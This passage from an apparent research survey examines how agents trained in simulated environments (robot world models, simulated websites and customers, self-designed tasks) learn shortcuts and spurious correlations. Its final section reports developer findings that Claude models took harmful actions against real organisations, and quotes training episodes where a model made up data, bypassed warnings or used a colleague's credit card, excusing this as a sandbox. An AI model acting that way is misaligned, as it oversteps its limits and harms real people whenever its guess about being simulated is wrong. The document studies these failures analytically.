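At the lowest temperature, the agent had a nearly perfect score in the simulator but did slightly worse than random play in the game. The simulated monsters never shot at that setting, whatever the agent did, so it could score well without exploiting a flaw in the simulator and had no chance to learn to dodge. At a temperature of 1.15, the simulator was harder than the game, and the agent survived longer in the game than in the simulator.

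Exploiting a model's error is different from learning a spurious correlation, although both can make a policy fail outside its simulator. The fireball trick worked because the agent reached situations that were unlike the recorded games, and the model predicted those situations incorrectly. In the cup example, the model predicts its recordings correctly, but the recordings are unrepresentative.

The remedies differ too. If the agent tried its trick in the real game, recordings of the attempt would correct the simulator. For harder tasks, Ha and Schmidhuber propose repeatedly having the trained agent collect new recordings and training the model on them. More recordings made with the worn gripper, however, would still show red cups slipping more often than blue ones. Raising the temperature wouldn't help either, because it would make every outcome less certain without removing that difference.

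A policy that exploits flaws in the simulator usually scores far higher in simulation than in the real world. If it has instead learned a spurious correlation, its real-world score may change little until it runs in scenes where that correlation no longer holds.

### World models that predict success whatever the robot does

Most robot recordings are successful demonstrations, because laboratories record skilled operators and often discard failures. A world model trained on them may learn to predict that a cup will be lifted whenever a gripper approaches it, regardless of what the gripper does next. This *success bias*, which some researchers call optimism bias, is a correlation between scene and outcome that holds in the demonstrations but not for a policy that is still learning.

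Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models Dream of Success*, give a short proof of why such data permit the bias. Let *x* be the scene and *a* the action, and suppose the recordings contain only one action for each scene, so that a = π(x). For any predictor f(x, a), there is another predictor,

h(x) = f(x, π(x)),

that ignores the action and makes the same prediction for every recording. Both have the same training error, so the recordings alone give no reason to prefer the predictor that uses the action. The proof concerns what the data can distinguish and doesn't establish that real networks ignore actions.

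In *MiraBench*, Yang, Shen and colleagues (2026) tested whether 12 versions of world models predict failure when an action should fail. They kept the scene the same and altered successful actions, for example by weakening the grip, releasing early or tilting the wrist. A model's failure-preservation score is the percentage of these cases in which it predicts a failure. Scores ranged from 12.8 to 87.2. The table shows two sizes of one model, DreamDojo, before and after further training on demonstrations that were mostly or entirely successful.

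| Model | Ordinary tasks completed (%) | Failures preserved (%) |
|---|---|---|
| DreamDojo, 2 billion parameters | 14.0 | 48.7 |
| The same, after further training | 92.0 | 23.1 |
| DreamDojo, 14 billion parameters | 18.0 | 12.8 |
| The same, after further training | 92.0 | 12.8 |

The extra training made both models much better at showing ordinary tasks, but the smaller one became worse at predicting failure. Part of that drop may simply reflect its improvement at showing completed tasks, because a model that can barely show one has fewer chances to show one wrongly. That can't explain why the larger model scored low on predicting failure before the extra training, when it completed only 18% of ordinary tasks.

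MiraBench assumes that the altered actions would fail, but Xu and colleagues found that this doesn't always hold. They tested similar alterations at several strengths in a physics simulator, and 1,196 of 1,680 altered sequences on one set of tasks still succeeded. On a real robot arm, where they used fewer kinds of alteration, most failed.

#### Optimism and indifference to the action

Xu and colleagues had run every sequence of actions, so they could test a model, Cosmos Policy, on verified failures. Cosmos Policy predicts a value for each sequence, and they counted values above 0.5 as predictions of success. The last column gives the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen success receives a higher value than a randomly chosen failure. A model that can't distinguish successes from failures has an AUROC of 0.5.

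| Task set | Failures rated as successes (%) | Successes rated as failures (%) | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO-Goal | 79.6 | 31.0 | 0.495 |
| LIBERO-Spatial | 64.0 | 36.3 | 0.522 |
| LIBERO-Object | 53.9 | 57.4 | 0.466 |
| LIBERO-10 | 2.5 | 99.1 | 0.483 |

The model predicted success too often on the first set and failure too often on the last, but it performed close to chance on all four because its predictions hardly depended on whether the action would work. A developer who checked only for too many predictions of success would have approved its performance on LIBERO-10, where it predicted failure for almost everything.

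Xu and colleagues then trained the model on altered sequences from LIBERO-Goal, both failures and successes. On that set, the share of failures rated as successes fell to 30.2% and the AUROC rose to 0.743, but false alarms rose to 38.0%.

The kind of failure added to the training data also made a difference. In a separate comparison, the researchers added 140 failures of one of two kinds, along with the same 580 successful altered sequences each time. The average gap between the values of successes and failures was 0.124 when the failures were altered versions of successful demonstrations, and 0.014 when they came from a policy's own unsuccessful attempts. Altered demonstrations show the same scene with different actions and outcomes, which should break the correlation between scene and outcome. This explanation is plausible but unproven, because the two sets also differed in the type and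 timing of the failures.

The bias also appeared on a physical arm that picks up cups. After the world model had adapted to the scene using successful demonstrations, an automatic measure classed its predictions for 65 of 71 verified failures as success-like. The measure probably exaggerates the problem, because it counted 13 predictions as successful on 15 held-out failures, while human judges counted 8.

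Besides wrongly predicting success, world models can wrongly predict that objects barely move. *Beyond the Happy Path* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared five world models with a baseline that copies the first frame and predicts that nothing moves. In clips that included pushes, slips and failed grasps, the best model's error in tracking objects was only 10.4% lower than the baseline's, and two models did worse than the baseline. The models tended to leave objects near their starting position even when the robot had pushed or turned them. Training on simulated successes and failures, with extra guidance about where surfaces moved, reduced Cosmos3 Nano's error by 28.2% but raised DreamDojo's from 9.57 to 11.62.

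#### What the bias would do to a policy

None of these three studies trained a policy inside a biased model, but a calculation with invented numbers shows the likely effect. Suppose a careful grasp really succeeds 80% of the time and a hasty one 30%, and the world model turns a share *b* of failures into successes. An action with a real success rate *s* then succeeds in the simulation at the rate

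s + b(1 − s),

and the difference between any two actions shrinks by a factor of 1 − b. If *b* is 0.8, the careful grasp succeeds 96% of the time in the simulation and the hasty one 86%. The careful grasp's advantage falls from 50 points to 10. If it also takes longer, and the reward includes a time penalty that costs it more than 0.1, the simulation will favour the hasty grasp.

A policy that copies successful videos would also copy some movements that fail on a real robot. If the videos had equal numbers of careful and hasty grasps, about 40% of those showing success would contain such movements, and a person judging the videos couldn't tell which ones.

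Correcting the predictions doesn't necessarily make the robot better at its tasks. Cosmos Policy chooses actions as well as predicting their results, so Xu and colleagues could test whether the correction improved its performance. Its success rate across the four sets of tasks was 96.6% with the correction and 96.8% after ordinary extra training. In another simulator, one version became more sensitive to altered actions but opened a drawer in only 17 of 30 attempts, down from 28.

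### Simulators that predict too many failures

Some evidence points the other way. Guo and colleagues ran three existing policies both in the world model Ctrl-World and on a real robot, starting from the same images. Ctrl-World predicted well whether a policy would follow its instructions, but it underestimated how often the policy would complete the task. It simulated collisions and sliding objects imprecisely, and it sometimes failed to reproduce the repeated attempts that policies make after a failure on the real robot. Its training data may also have prevented success bias, since about 19,000 of the DROID recordings are failures.

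Google DeepMind's *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025) describes a larger comparison. The team adapted Veo 2, a video generator, to predict what a two-armed robot's four cameras would see, and compared its predictions with more than 1,600 real trials of eight versions of a policy on five tasks. The simulator ranked the versions accurately, but again predicted lower success rates than the robot achieved.

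These results don't contradict those of Xu and colleagues, who also found success-like predictions in versions of Ctrl-World adapted to new scenes with successful demonstrations. A model can predict too few successes overall and still fail to identify a particular bad action, as Cosmos Policy did on LIBERO-10.

Google DeepMind also used an image editor to alter the starting scenes by adding a red, green or blue cloth, placing soft toys nearby, or replacing the object the robot had to handle. The simulator predicted that the toys would lower the best policy's success rate the least, the cloth more, and the new objects the most. The team rebuilt the scenes with real props and found nearly the same order. The correlation between predicted and real success rates was 0.86, based on only a handful of conditions.

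The effect of the cloth suggests that the policy had learned to depend on the background. In a video of one failure with a new object, the policy was told to put a pink brush in a bowl but reached for a banana, a more familiar object.

A simulator can rank policies in the same order as real-world tests and still contain spurious correlations. If red cups slipped too often in the simulator for every policy, all the simulated scores would fall together and the ranking would still be correct. These policies had also learned from real demonstrations, so they had no chance to adapt to the simulator's errors. A policy trained inside the simulator, like the Doom agent, would have that chance.

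### Gains from training on generated experience

Training in generated worlds can still produce large improvements. Guo and colleagues varied the instructions and the arm's starting position, generated 400 videos per task and kept the 25 to 50 that people judged successful. After fine-tuning on these, π0.5's average success rate on tasks with unfamiliar objects and instructions rose from 38.7% to 83.4%. Much of the benefit probably came from learning which object an instruction meant, which doesn't require accurate physics. Guo and colleagues don't expect the video model to be accurate enough to improve π0.5's physical skill on familiar instructions.

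Zhu and colleagues report that WMPO improved policies both in simulation and on a real robot, and that the policies learned to correct their own mistakes. A policy could hardly learn this in a world model that always predicted success, because it would never encounter a mistake to correct. The result therefore suggests that success bias isn't an inevitable obstacle.

*Do Robotic World Models Really Follow Actions?* (2026) provides more direct evidence that a generator's accuracy affects the policy. It applies the same policy improvement procedure with two world models, Ctrl-World trained on expert demonstrations and WorldSync, designed to follow actions more closely. Both runs started from the same policy and used the same amount of real interaction, generated experience and policy training. In a simulated bin-emptying task, 553 of WorldSync's 3,000 generated attempts passed the quality filters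 in the first round, compared with 452 of Ctrl-World's.

On four real-robot tasks, including stacking cups and packing a box, policies trained with WorldSync had success rates 12 to 24 percentage points higher. Each rate came from 25 trials, so a 12-point difference means three more successes. If both rates were near 70%, chance would typically produce a difference of about 13 points on a single task. Chance is a less likely explanation for the overall result because the advantage appeared on all four tasks.

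These gains do not rule out spurious correlations in the generated worlds. A policy that starts at a 39% success rate can improve greatly while also learning a shortcut, and the average success rate reveals the shortcut only if the test scenes break the correlation. Selecting a few dozen videos per task can also introduce accidental correlations, for instance if most of the successful videos happen to have the same lighting.

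### Scenes arranged by a language model

Developers can also have a language model arrange a 3D scene and leave the physics to a conventional simulator. The model then affects what the agent encounters, but not the results of its actions. Yeo, Weerakoon and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Adaptive Environment Generation for Training Embodied Agents*, built such a system for agents that must find objects in a home.

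The system starts with an apartment from ProcTHOR, a program that assembles furnished rooms. A language model takes an overhead picture of the agent's path, identifies problems such as passing too close to furniture, and suggests how to make the next scene harder. In a separate step, the same model carries out the suggestions by moving or turning one object at a time. Ordinary code slides each object towards its new position and stops it before it hits anything. The model receives the updated picture before making its next change.

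The system might, for example, create narrower passages for an agent that cuts corners. But if the model usually narrows the route to the refrigerator by moving chairs, this could introduce a correlation, and an agent might learn to head for clusters of chairs. The collision check would accept these scenes because it only tests whether the furniture fits. The model can only move and rotate objects, however, so it can't give the target a characteristic colour, as a video generator could.

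Yeo and colleagues present the system as a proof of concept. They showed that it can produce altered scenes but haven't yet trained an agent on them, so neither the hoped-for benefit nor this possible shortcut has experimental support.

In a 2025 workshop talk, Philip Ball and Stephen Spencer presented Genie 3 as a way to train agents in an unlimited range of generated worlds. This offers more variety than rearranging furniture, but less control. According to Yeo and colleagues, prompts don't allow the precise changes to a scene that their method needs. A researcher who wanted to change only a cup's colour would have the same difficulty, because a new prompt might also change the table, the lighting or the room.

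### Road users in generated traffic

Developers of driving systems also build simulators from world models. Google DeepMind cites GAIA-3, a model from the driving company Wayve, as a parallel effort to test safety by editing generated scenes. Spurious correlations are a particular concern here because a driving policy has to predict what road users will do from how they look and move.

Suppose a world model is trained on recordings in which children in school uniform mostly cross where a guard stops the traffic. The model could learn that people in uniform wait at the kerb, and show them waiting on every street. A driving policy trained in that model would have little reason to slow down for them. Ding and colleagues showed that driving policies can learn such habits, although they deliberately built the correlations into a conventional simulator.

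Developers could check for this with a factorial audit of the simulator, changing only what the pedestrians at a crossing wear and counting how many step into the road.

### Following one attribute into a policy

None of these studies links a single attribute to a single behaviour in a world model and then checks whether a policy trained in that model learns the correlation. The WorldSync comparison relates the choice of generator to real-robot performance, but its two world models differ in how well they follow actions in general. Google DeepMind's experiment with coloured cloths isolates an attribute, but the policy had learned from real recordings. The studies of success bias find a specific correlation in the generator, but they don't train a policy inside the biased model to see what the policy learns.

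An experiment based on the cup example could cover all the steps. Researchers would record successful and failed grasps of red and blue cups in equal numbers, then make a biased copy of the data by removing some successful red grasps and the same number of failed blue ones. The overall success rate would stay at one half, so any difference between world models trained on the two sets would be hard to attribute to general success bias. The researchers would then train one policy in each world model and test both on real cups of each colour.

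If the test used 25 trials per policy and success rates were near 50%, the researchers would have a good chance of detecting a difference only if it was about 40 points or larger. Detecting a 10-point difference on red cups would take about 390 trials per policy, or 780 in total. That is a lot for a university laboratory, but less than half the number that Google DeepMind ran to check its simulator.

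## Training against simulated websites, tools and users

Agents that do office work or customer service act through web pages, software tools and conversations, so a language model can simulate most of what they encounter. Researchers can also test these agents fairly cheaply on existing benchmarks, which include working online shops, other websites and office programs. Agents trained in simulation often improve on these benchmarks, which shows that useful behaviour transfers. It is harder to tell whether shortcuts transfer too, because a success rate doesn't show what an agent relied on.

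### Fixed records and improvised replies

A language model can build a simulated shop in advance, as in Agent World Model, or generate it one reply at a time with no underlying database, as in Simia. Wang and colleagues treat Agent World Model's database as the full state of the environment. The agent sees only what the tools return.

Suppose the model tends to give fraudulent refund requests nighttime timestamps. If the simulated shop has a database, the model fills in the requests before training starts, and a developer can check the timestamps then. If the simulator instead invents requests during training, the pattern can appear in any of them, so the developer has to save the conversations and audit them later.

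Model-written code can also introduce spurious correlations. If GPT-5 usually lists the newest orders first and usually writes tasks about the newest order, an agent can learn to pick the first row without reading the dates.

An improvised reply can also depend on what the agent has just done. If an agent guesses a customer number that doesn't exist, a real database returns an error, but a language model simulating one may invent a matching customer. Li and colleagues' simulator invented a missing airline profile in much the same way. An agent that often receives such replies could learn that guessing works.

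A little of this help in each reply adds up over an episode. Suppose one real tool call in twenty fails, and the simulator turns four-fifths of those failures into plausible successes. About 40% of ten-call episodes would contain at least one failure with the real tools, but only about 10% would in the simulation, so the agent would get far less practice at recovering from errors.

### Many conversations from a few examples

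Simia can train an agent through rewards, but it can also produce conversations for the agent to imitate. The process has four steps:

1. A language model checks that an example conversation, called a *seed*, is complete, logical and correctly formatted.
2. The researchers put the seed into a prompt with the tool descriptions and the rules of the task.
3. GPT-5 or o4-mini writes a new conversation in one pass, including the customer's requests, the agent's reasoning and the tools' replies.
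4. A program repairs formatting errors and discards conversations that use tools that don't exist.

The last step checks only the form of the conversations, so it would accept a set in which every fraud happened at night. An agent could learn this correlation without any reward. The same model writes both the customer's messages and the agent's decision, so if its simulated agent cites the hour as a reason to refuse a refund, the trained agent learns to do the same.

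Li and colleagues generated 90,000 conversations from about 5,000 airline and retail seeds, and 30,000 from only 76 office seeds. Generating nearly 400 conversations per office seed can turn sampling noise into a lasting bias. Suppose an attribute should appear in half of all office tasks but appears in 60% of the 76 seeds. A gap at least that large, in either direction, would occur by chance about one time in twelve. If the generated conversations keep the same proportion, the attribute appears in about 60% of all 30,000, and the chance imbalance looks like a reliable pattern because the sample is so large.

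The table gives average success rates for models tested in environments that Simia didn't generate. τ²-Bench covers customer service, OfficeBench covers work across office applications, and AgentBench here combines operating-system tasks with two kinds of web task.

| Model and test | Before training (%) | Seeds only (%) | Simulated conversations (%) | With simulated rewards added (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
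| Qwen3-8B, τ²-Bench airline | 16.0 | 22.7 | 46.7 | 49.0 |
| Qwen3-8B, τ²-Bench retail | 31.6 | 48.7 | 51.9 | 52.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, OfficeBench | 19.2 | 25.9 | 42.6 | 49.6 |
| Qwen3-8B, AgentBench | 32.8 | 40.6 | 42.6 | – |

Simulated conversations helped much more than the seeds alone in the airline and office tasks, but only slightly more in retail and on AgentBench. The gains can't come from memorising the simulator's invented customers, because the benchmarks contain different ones. But the airline and retail seeds come from the same distribution as an earlier version of the benchmark, so the test closely resembles the training.

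As with the robot policies, these scores would reveal a shortcut only if the benchmark broke the correlation behind it.

### Simulated websites where clicks usually work

*WebWorld* (Xiao, Tu and colleagues, 2026) trained a simulator on recordings of real websites. The simulator receives an instruction and the history of pages and actions, then predicts the next page, usually as a structured list of its text and controls. The recordings include 293,000 from programs that clicked at random, 38,000 from agents exploring on their own, and 94,000 from agents that completed set tasks. The researchers discarded failed attempts at the set tasks. Converted recordings and other data brought the total to 1.06 million.

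Even when a simulator is trained on recordings of real websites, filtering changes how often different sites and events appear in the data. A language model rated the sites for qualities such as accessibility and engineering, and the researchers dropped the ones that scored below average. They also removed every step in which an action had no visible effect, for example because a page failed to load, so the remaining data has few examples of clicks that do nothing.

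Xiao and colleagues report a corresponding fault in the finished simulator, which produces overly optimistic outcomes that "cater to the agent's action". They call this sycophancy and warn that it could hinder learning. Plausible causes include the filters and the underlying language model's training as a helpful assistant. The effect resembles the success bias of robot world models.

The researchers then used WebWorld to create 8,000 training examples. A language model first made a specific task vague, for example by changing a flight to London on 15 March to a flight to "somewhere on sometime". An agent pursued the vague goal in the simulator, and its actions became the basis for a new specific task. The agent then attempted that task, and the researchers kept only the successful attempts. This produces varied tasks, but the new city and date come from the models. If the simulated pages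 pair certain cities with certain dates, the tasks can repeat those pairings.

Training on these examples raised the success rate of Qwen3-8B from 49.4% to 59.3% on MiniWoB++, a set of small web tasks, and from 9.8% to 20.7% on WebArena, a set of working websites hosted for testing. The larger Qwen3-14B's success rate on WebArena rose from 15.1% to 24.3%. Within WebArena, the smaller model's success rate rose from 5.0% to 23.3% on a Reddit-like forum but fell from 18.2% to 17.5% in the category for other sites. The smaller model also took an average of 19 steps on WebArena, up from 15. The extra steps might reflect greater persistence, or repeated attempts at actions that would have worked in the simulator.

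Xiao and colleagues also checked how realistic the simulated pages were by asking a language model to choose between a simulated page and a real one. The smallest WebWorld model scored 42.2 with GPT-4o as the judge and 31.7 with Claude Opus 4.1, where 50 would mean that the judge couldn't tell the pages apart. This test can't reveal a correlation that appears only across thousands of pages. The researchers acknowledge that their web data may contain demographic biases, but these scores don't measure those biases.

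### Tasks matched to the agent's ability

*GenEnv* trains the simulator along with the agent. The agent earns a reward for matching a target action or answer, while the simulator earns

exp[−β(p − 0.5)²],

where p is the agent's success rate on a batch of tasks and β sets how quickly the reward falls away from the target. The simulator therefore does best when the agent succeeds half the time. The reason is that the strength of the agent's learning signal is roughly proportional to p(1 − p), which is largest at one half and zero for tasks that the agent always or never completes.

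GenEnv's largest reported gain over baselines with 7 billion parameters is 40.3%, across five existing benchmarks that include tool use, household tasks and travel planning. It also did better than a method that used Gemini 2.5 Pro to write a fixed set of extra data, although that set was 3.3 times larger.

The simulator's reward depends only on difficulty, so its effect on shortcuts is uncertain. The refund agent that decides only by the hour is right on 88% of the generated requests. The simulator could lower this to 50% by writing equal numbers of requests that follow and break the pattern, so that the hour no longer predicts the right decision. It could also keep the pattern and add difficult calculations that the agent gets wrong half the time. Either change would earn the full reward.

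GenEnv also excludes batches from the simulator's training when the agent's success rate is more than ten points from the target. At the refund agent's 88% success rate, its batches would give the simulator no feedback. To get any, the simulator would have to produce much harder batches by chance, and those might not contain any daytime frauds.

### Customers who always answer

The audits found that simulated customers are often more cooperative than real ones, and an agent can learn to depend on their cooperation. Suppose an agent solves 70% of problems straight away and 90% if it first asks the customer three questions. Asking works better in training if simulated customers always answer. But if 10% of the remaining real customers leave after each question, only 73% are still there after the third, and the agent solves about 66% of problems (0.9 × 0.73), fewer than the 70% it would have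 solved without asking.

Testing whether this happens requires training an agent with simulated customers and then trying it with real people. The Simia results can't settle the question because GPT-4.1, at temperature zero, played the customers in τ²-Bench. In the earlier comparison by Seshadri and colleagues, real people played the customers, but they hadn't trained the agent in the simulation.

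A direct test would train two agents from the same base model, one with ordinary simulated customers and the other with simulated customers who give up as often as real people do. Real people would then use both agents. If the first agent asked more questions and lost more customers, researchers could attribute the difference to the simulator.

### Fictional worlds without a language model

A developer can avoid a language model's habits by writing the rules of the environment by hand. *PhantomEnvironments* (Kabra, Saravana Selvam and colleagues, 2026) does this for agents that answer questions by searching documents. It uses no language model to write any part of the fictional world, its questions or its answers. A program creates 1,000 fictional people in 100 family trees and gives them friends, jobs, hobbies and birth dates. It writes an article about each person from a template, then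 combines relationships into questions, such as "Who is the sister of the friend of Alice's parent?" Another program works out the correct answers by logic.

The researchers trained four small language models on about 55,000 of these questions. All four improved on all six independently built tests, most of which use real Wikipedia articles. For Qwen2.5-7B, the average F1 score rose from 25.5 to 48.4. F1 measures how closely the words of an answer match those of the correct one, on a scale of 0 to 100.

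Kabra and colleagues also trained models on the same number of real questions, based on Wikipedia articles from 2018. The table compares the two kinds of training for Qwen2.5-3B, using one run of each.

| Test | Before training | Fictional world | Real questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, based on the same Wikipedia articles | 40.1 | 61.5 | 65.9 |
| SynthWorlds, real names | 17.7 | 35.9 | 37.6 |
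| SynthWorlds, invented names | 9.9 | 34.8 | 25.1 |
| FRAMES, newer Wikipedia articles | 12.6 | 27.6 | 21.3 |

The two SynthWorlds tests differ only in whether the people and places are real, so a model that relies on remembered facts should do better on the test with real names. Averaged over two training runs, this advantage was 8 points before training, 11 after training on real questions and 0 after training in the fictional world. The real questions apparently rewarded the model for using its memory, which often agreed with the articles, while in the fictional world it had no relevant facts to remember. Real training data can therefore teach a shortcut that a simulation removes, although fictional training didn't remove the advantage completely in every model.

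#### Shortcuts from hand-written rules

Setting the frequencies by hand doesn't guarantee that they are right. The program that Kabra and colleagues adapted built each chain of relationships from one fixed end. As a result, people at the edges of the network, such as those with few friends, were too often the answer, and an agent could have used a person's position in the network as a clue. The researchers changed the procedure to start at a random point in the chain and extend it in both directions. They could find and correct this bias because it came from a short, readable rule, whereas a similar bias in a language model can't be corrected by changing a single line of code.

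Another problem appeared only after training. In one version of the environment, the questions contained up to three extra details, such as a person's exact birth date. A search engine could often find the right article from a rare detail alone, so agents learned to paste the whole question into the search box instead of breaking it into steps. They still did this in the large majority of cases on the real tests, where questions rarely contain such details. When a search failed, they usually reworded the same query.

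For example, one test question asks which song Paul McCartney wrote for the performer of "Valotte". The agent trained with extra details searched six times, using nearly the whole question as its query, and gave the wrong song. The agent trained without them first identified the performer as Julian Lennon, then searched for the song McCartney wrote for him and correctly answered "Hey Jude".

Few studies track a regularity from a simulated environment to a policy and then to independent tests, as this experiment does. The two agents trained on the same fictional articles and differed only in their questions. Kabra and colleagues illustrate the habit with this pair of searches and describe it as widespread, but don't give an exact rate. The regularity came from a hand-written rule, so the experiment doesn't show how often language models produce similar ones.

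A fictional world also lacks many true correlations and most of the variety of human writing. For example, the program that generates it can assign jobs and birth dates independently, although in reality retired people are usually older. These losses may matter less than accurate answers for a search agent, but a customer-service agent needs to handle vague requests and changes of mind, which are much harder to write as rules.

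### What agents fail to notice

An agent could also learn what its environment usually contains and ignore everything else. In *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore*, Engländer, Althammer and colleagues (2026) placed complete solutions in three existing benchmarks and measured whether agents used them. In Terminal-Bench, where agents work at a computer's command line, each solution was a file in the agent's working folder. Agents found the file in 79–81% of all runs and opened or otherwise used it in 37–50% of all runs, which is roughly 46–63% of the runs in which they found it.

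In AppWorld, a simulation of everyday apps such as email and calendars, the help text listed a command that returned the complete solution. This text appeared in 97.5% of gpt-oss-120b's runs, but the model used the command in 0.5%. In Terminal-Bench, explicitly telling the same model to run the solution file raised its use of the file from 37% to 95%.

The agents might have left the solution unused because they considered it a trap or a form of cheating. To check, the researchers had another language model classify the agents' written reasoning in runs where they found the solution but didn't use it. It found no cases where an agent said it suspected a trap, and at most 4.9% where an agent said it preferred its own approach. Usually the reasoning didn't mention the solution, or mentioned it without following up. Written reasoning may not include every reason, but these results make deliberate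 avoidance less likely.

Engländer and colleagues suggest that training causes this inattention. In the successful examples that agents learn from, the environment gives the expected replies, so an agent never has to revise its plan because of something it wasn't looking for. If so, unexpected information is unimportant during training, and the agent learns to treat it that way.

The researchers fine-tuned one model on three sets of tasks to investigate the role of training data. The last column of the table shows the share of runs in which the agent used the solution, divided by the share in which it found the solution.

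| Test | Training tasks | Found solution (%) | Used solution (%) | Used when found (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench | Varied command-line tasks | 79.7 | 50.3 | 63 |
| Terminal-Bench | AppWorld | 65.6 | 40.8 | 62 |
| Terminal-Bench | Software repairs | 72.9 | 47.5 | 65 |
| AppWorld | Varied command-line tasks | 90.8 | 6.3 | 7 |
| AppWorld | AppWorld | 98.4 | 3.7 | 4 |
| SWE-Bench | Varied command-line tasks | 93.9 | 14.8 | 16 |
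| SWE-Bench | Software repairs | 93.0 | 21.5 | 23 |

The AppWorld results fit the explanation. In all three pairs of training runs, agents trained on AppWorld itself ignored the solution more often than agents trained on varied tasks. On Terminal-Bench, however, the agents trained on AppWorld used fewer solutions mainly because they found fewer. On SWE-Bench, which consists of software repairs, familiarity had the opposite effect, and agents trained on similar tasks used the solution more often. That comparison rests on a single training run for each set of training tasks.

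The training data differed in more than the range of tasks. All the examples came from gpt-oss-120b, and the researchers kept only the shortest of its successful attempts at each task. This selection probably removed attempts in which the agent stopped to investigate something unexpected, so it could discourage curiosity regardless of what the environment contained.

The researchers tried three ways of training agents to pay more attention, but none made them use the solutions more. In one, they removed files and put them back while the agent worked, which should have taught it that the environment can change unexpectedly. This method's failure counts against the simplest version of the explanation, though one attempt can't rule it out. A stronger test would use the same tasks in two sets of environments, with useful unexpected files in only one of them.

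Other results suggest causes outside the fine-tuning. Giving agents a dedicated tool for editing files made them less likely to use a solution they had found, even when their fine-tuning hadn't included that tool. More reasoning raised gpt-oss-120b's use of solutions on Terminal-Bench from 11% to 37%. The experiments don't cover the leading models of late 2026, which may behave differently.

Wang and colleagues suspect that the reward for using tools caused the lower hallucination score in Agent World Model. The mix of tasks in the environments might also explain it, because GPT-5 writes the tools to fit the tasks and the agent rarely meets a task for which no suitable tool exists. Adding such tasks while keeping the reward the same would help separate the two explanations.

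### Agents that design their own environments

Some researchers now let the model in training redesign its own environment. This may target the model's weaknesses better than an outside designer could, but any assumptions the model builds into the environment could go untested.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this idea in *From Trainee to Trainer* with a puzzle in which several agents must cross a grid without colliding or falling into holes. The model being trained, Qwen3-4B, plans all the agents' moves. After each round, it receives a summary of its failures and sets three numbers for each of eight grid sizes: the share of puzzles of that size, the share of squares with holes, and the share of puzzles in which an agent has to wait. An ordinary program then creates 4,000 new puzzles to match these numbers.

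The researchers trained the model on puzzles with two agents and tested it on puzzles with more. The table gives the percentage of puzzles for which the model found a valid set of paths.

| Agents in the puzzle | Before training (%) | Random settings (%) | Settings chosen by the model (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 14.8 | 40.4 | 51.7 |
| 4 | 3.4 | 26.7 | 33.1 |
| 5 | 1.4 | 15.1 | 18.7 |

The partly trained model also chose better settings than the original model, which suggests that training improved its ability to diagnose its weaknesses. The experiment limits the risk of shared blind spots in two ways. A program creates the puzzles, so the model can't introduce its own stereotypes, and the researchers measure failures on a fixed set of puzzles that the model didn't choose.

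Those features don't protect against a fault in the program itself. If the program always put the agents near the left edge, none of the model's 24 settings could change that. The fixed set would have the same fault because the same program made it, so a model that had learned to rely on that position would have no failures to correct. The test puzzles come from the same family too, so scores on them wouldn't reveal the problem.

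Other systems give the model much more control. In *SPADE* (2026), a single model writes environments as code and learns to solve them. The system rewards the model's designer role according to an estimate of the solver's regret, to keep the environments at the edge of what the solver can do. Training a 30-billion-parameter model on games raised its average score on separate reasoning and coding tests by 8.1 points. Applying the method to tool use raised scores by 13.9 points on one test and 5.7 on another.

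*Agent-World* (2026), a separate project from Agent World Model, relies on one outside model at many stages instead of having the trained model design everything. That model, GPT-OSS-120B, finds environments, writes tasks, code and scoring criteria, and diagnoses the agent's failures. If it associates fraud with nighttime, it could write that pattern into the tasks and then miss it when diagnosing failures.

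Rewarding regret could weaken such a pattern, as other adaptive curricula might, but only if the designer sometimes writes a daytime fraud. If it places 80% of frauds at night, a batch of ten frauds has an 89% chance of including at least one in the daytime. If it places 99.9% at night, even a batch of 200 has only an 18% chance. Self-design is therefore least likely to correct the strongest correlations, unless outside material supplies exceptions. SPADE draws on existing text to design environments, and that text could supply exceptions if it describes daytime frauds.

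## Developers' reports: what production models learned from simulation

Companies that sell AI models train them in many simulated environments that outsiders can't inspect, so evidence about what those models learned comes mostly from the companies. In 2026, several Claude models took harmful actions against real organisations during security exercises that a configuration error had left connected to the internet. In some cases, the models had first concluded that the internet was simulated. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic, Claude's developer, looked for the source of this conclusion in the models' training.

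### An assumption that is nearly always right in training

Many of Claude's training environments are simulations, or at least don't connect the model to anything real. Anthropic suggests that its models may therefore tend to conclude that they are in a simulation whenever they are uncertain, since that conclusion is correct in training.

An invented example shows how strong the lean could be. Suppose one training episode in 1,000 involves a real system, and a genuine security certificate is 100 times as common in real systems as in simulated ones. For an agent that sees such a certificate,

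odds that the system is real = 100 × 1/999 ≈ 0.1,

which is a probability of about 9%. If half the systems that the agent encounters after training are real, the same certificate should raise the probability to 99%. An agent that kept the odds from training would interpret the certificate correctly and still reach the wrong conclusion.

This correlation comes from simulation itself. The refund agent's problem would disappear if the generator dated frauds more realistically, but even if a simulated website matched real ones in every detail, an agent could still learn that its actions there affect nobody. Anthropic doesn't attribute this assumption to any unprompted choice by a generator, so the case is evidence about simulated training in general.

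Generators might still supply some of the cues. A language model writes the human messages in Anthropic's simulated tests, and Anthropic notes that they can read that way. An agent that took this style as a sign of simulation would be right in training but could be wrong when a real person used a language model to write an email.

The assumption leads to harm only if the agent also infers that harmful actions are acceptable in a simulation. Anthropic objects to that inference even when the agent is in a simulation, because models may not be able to tell reliably whether their environment is real.

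### What the training records contained

Anthropic used language models to search its training records for episodes in which a model did something reckless, dishonest or destructive and excused it because the setting was simulated. This happened in about 0.025% of the reinforcement learning episodes of Claude Mythos 5, the model in the most serious incident. The cases were concentrated in a subset of tasks that used a computer's graphical interface. Some of these tasks were faulty and the intended solution wasn't available, so the model tried other ways to finish, such as making up data or bypassing warnings. In one episode, it noted that buying a ticket with a colleague's credit card might be financial misuse, then decided to go ahead because it was in a sandbox, a sealed test environment.

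The table gives the percentage of episodes with such excuses in certain interactive computer and website tasks, where the behaviour was more common than in training overall.

| Model | Early in training (%) | Late in training (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 | – | 0.21 |
| Mythos 5 | 0.65 | 0.14 |
| Opus 4.6 | – | 0.089 |
| Mythos Preview | – | 0.081 |
| Opus 4.8 | – | 0.074 |
| Mythos 5.1 | – | 0.022 |

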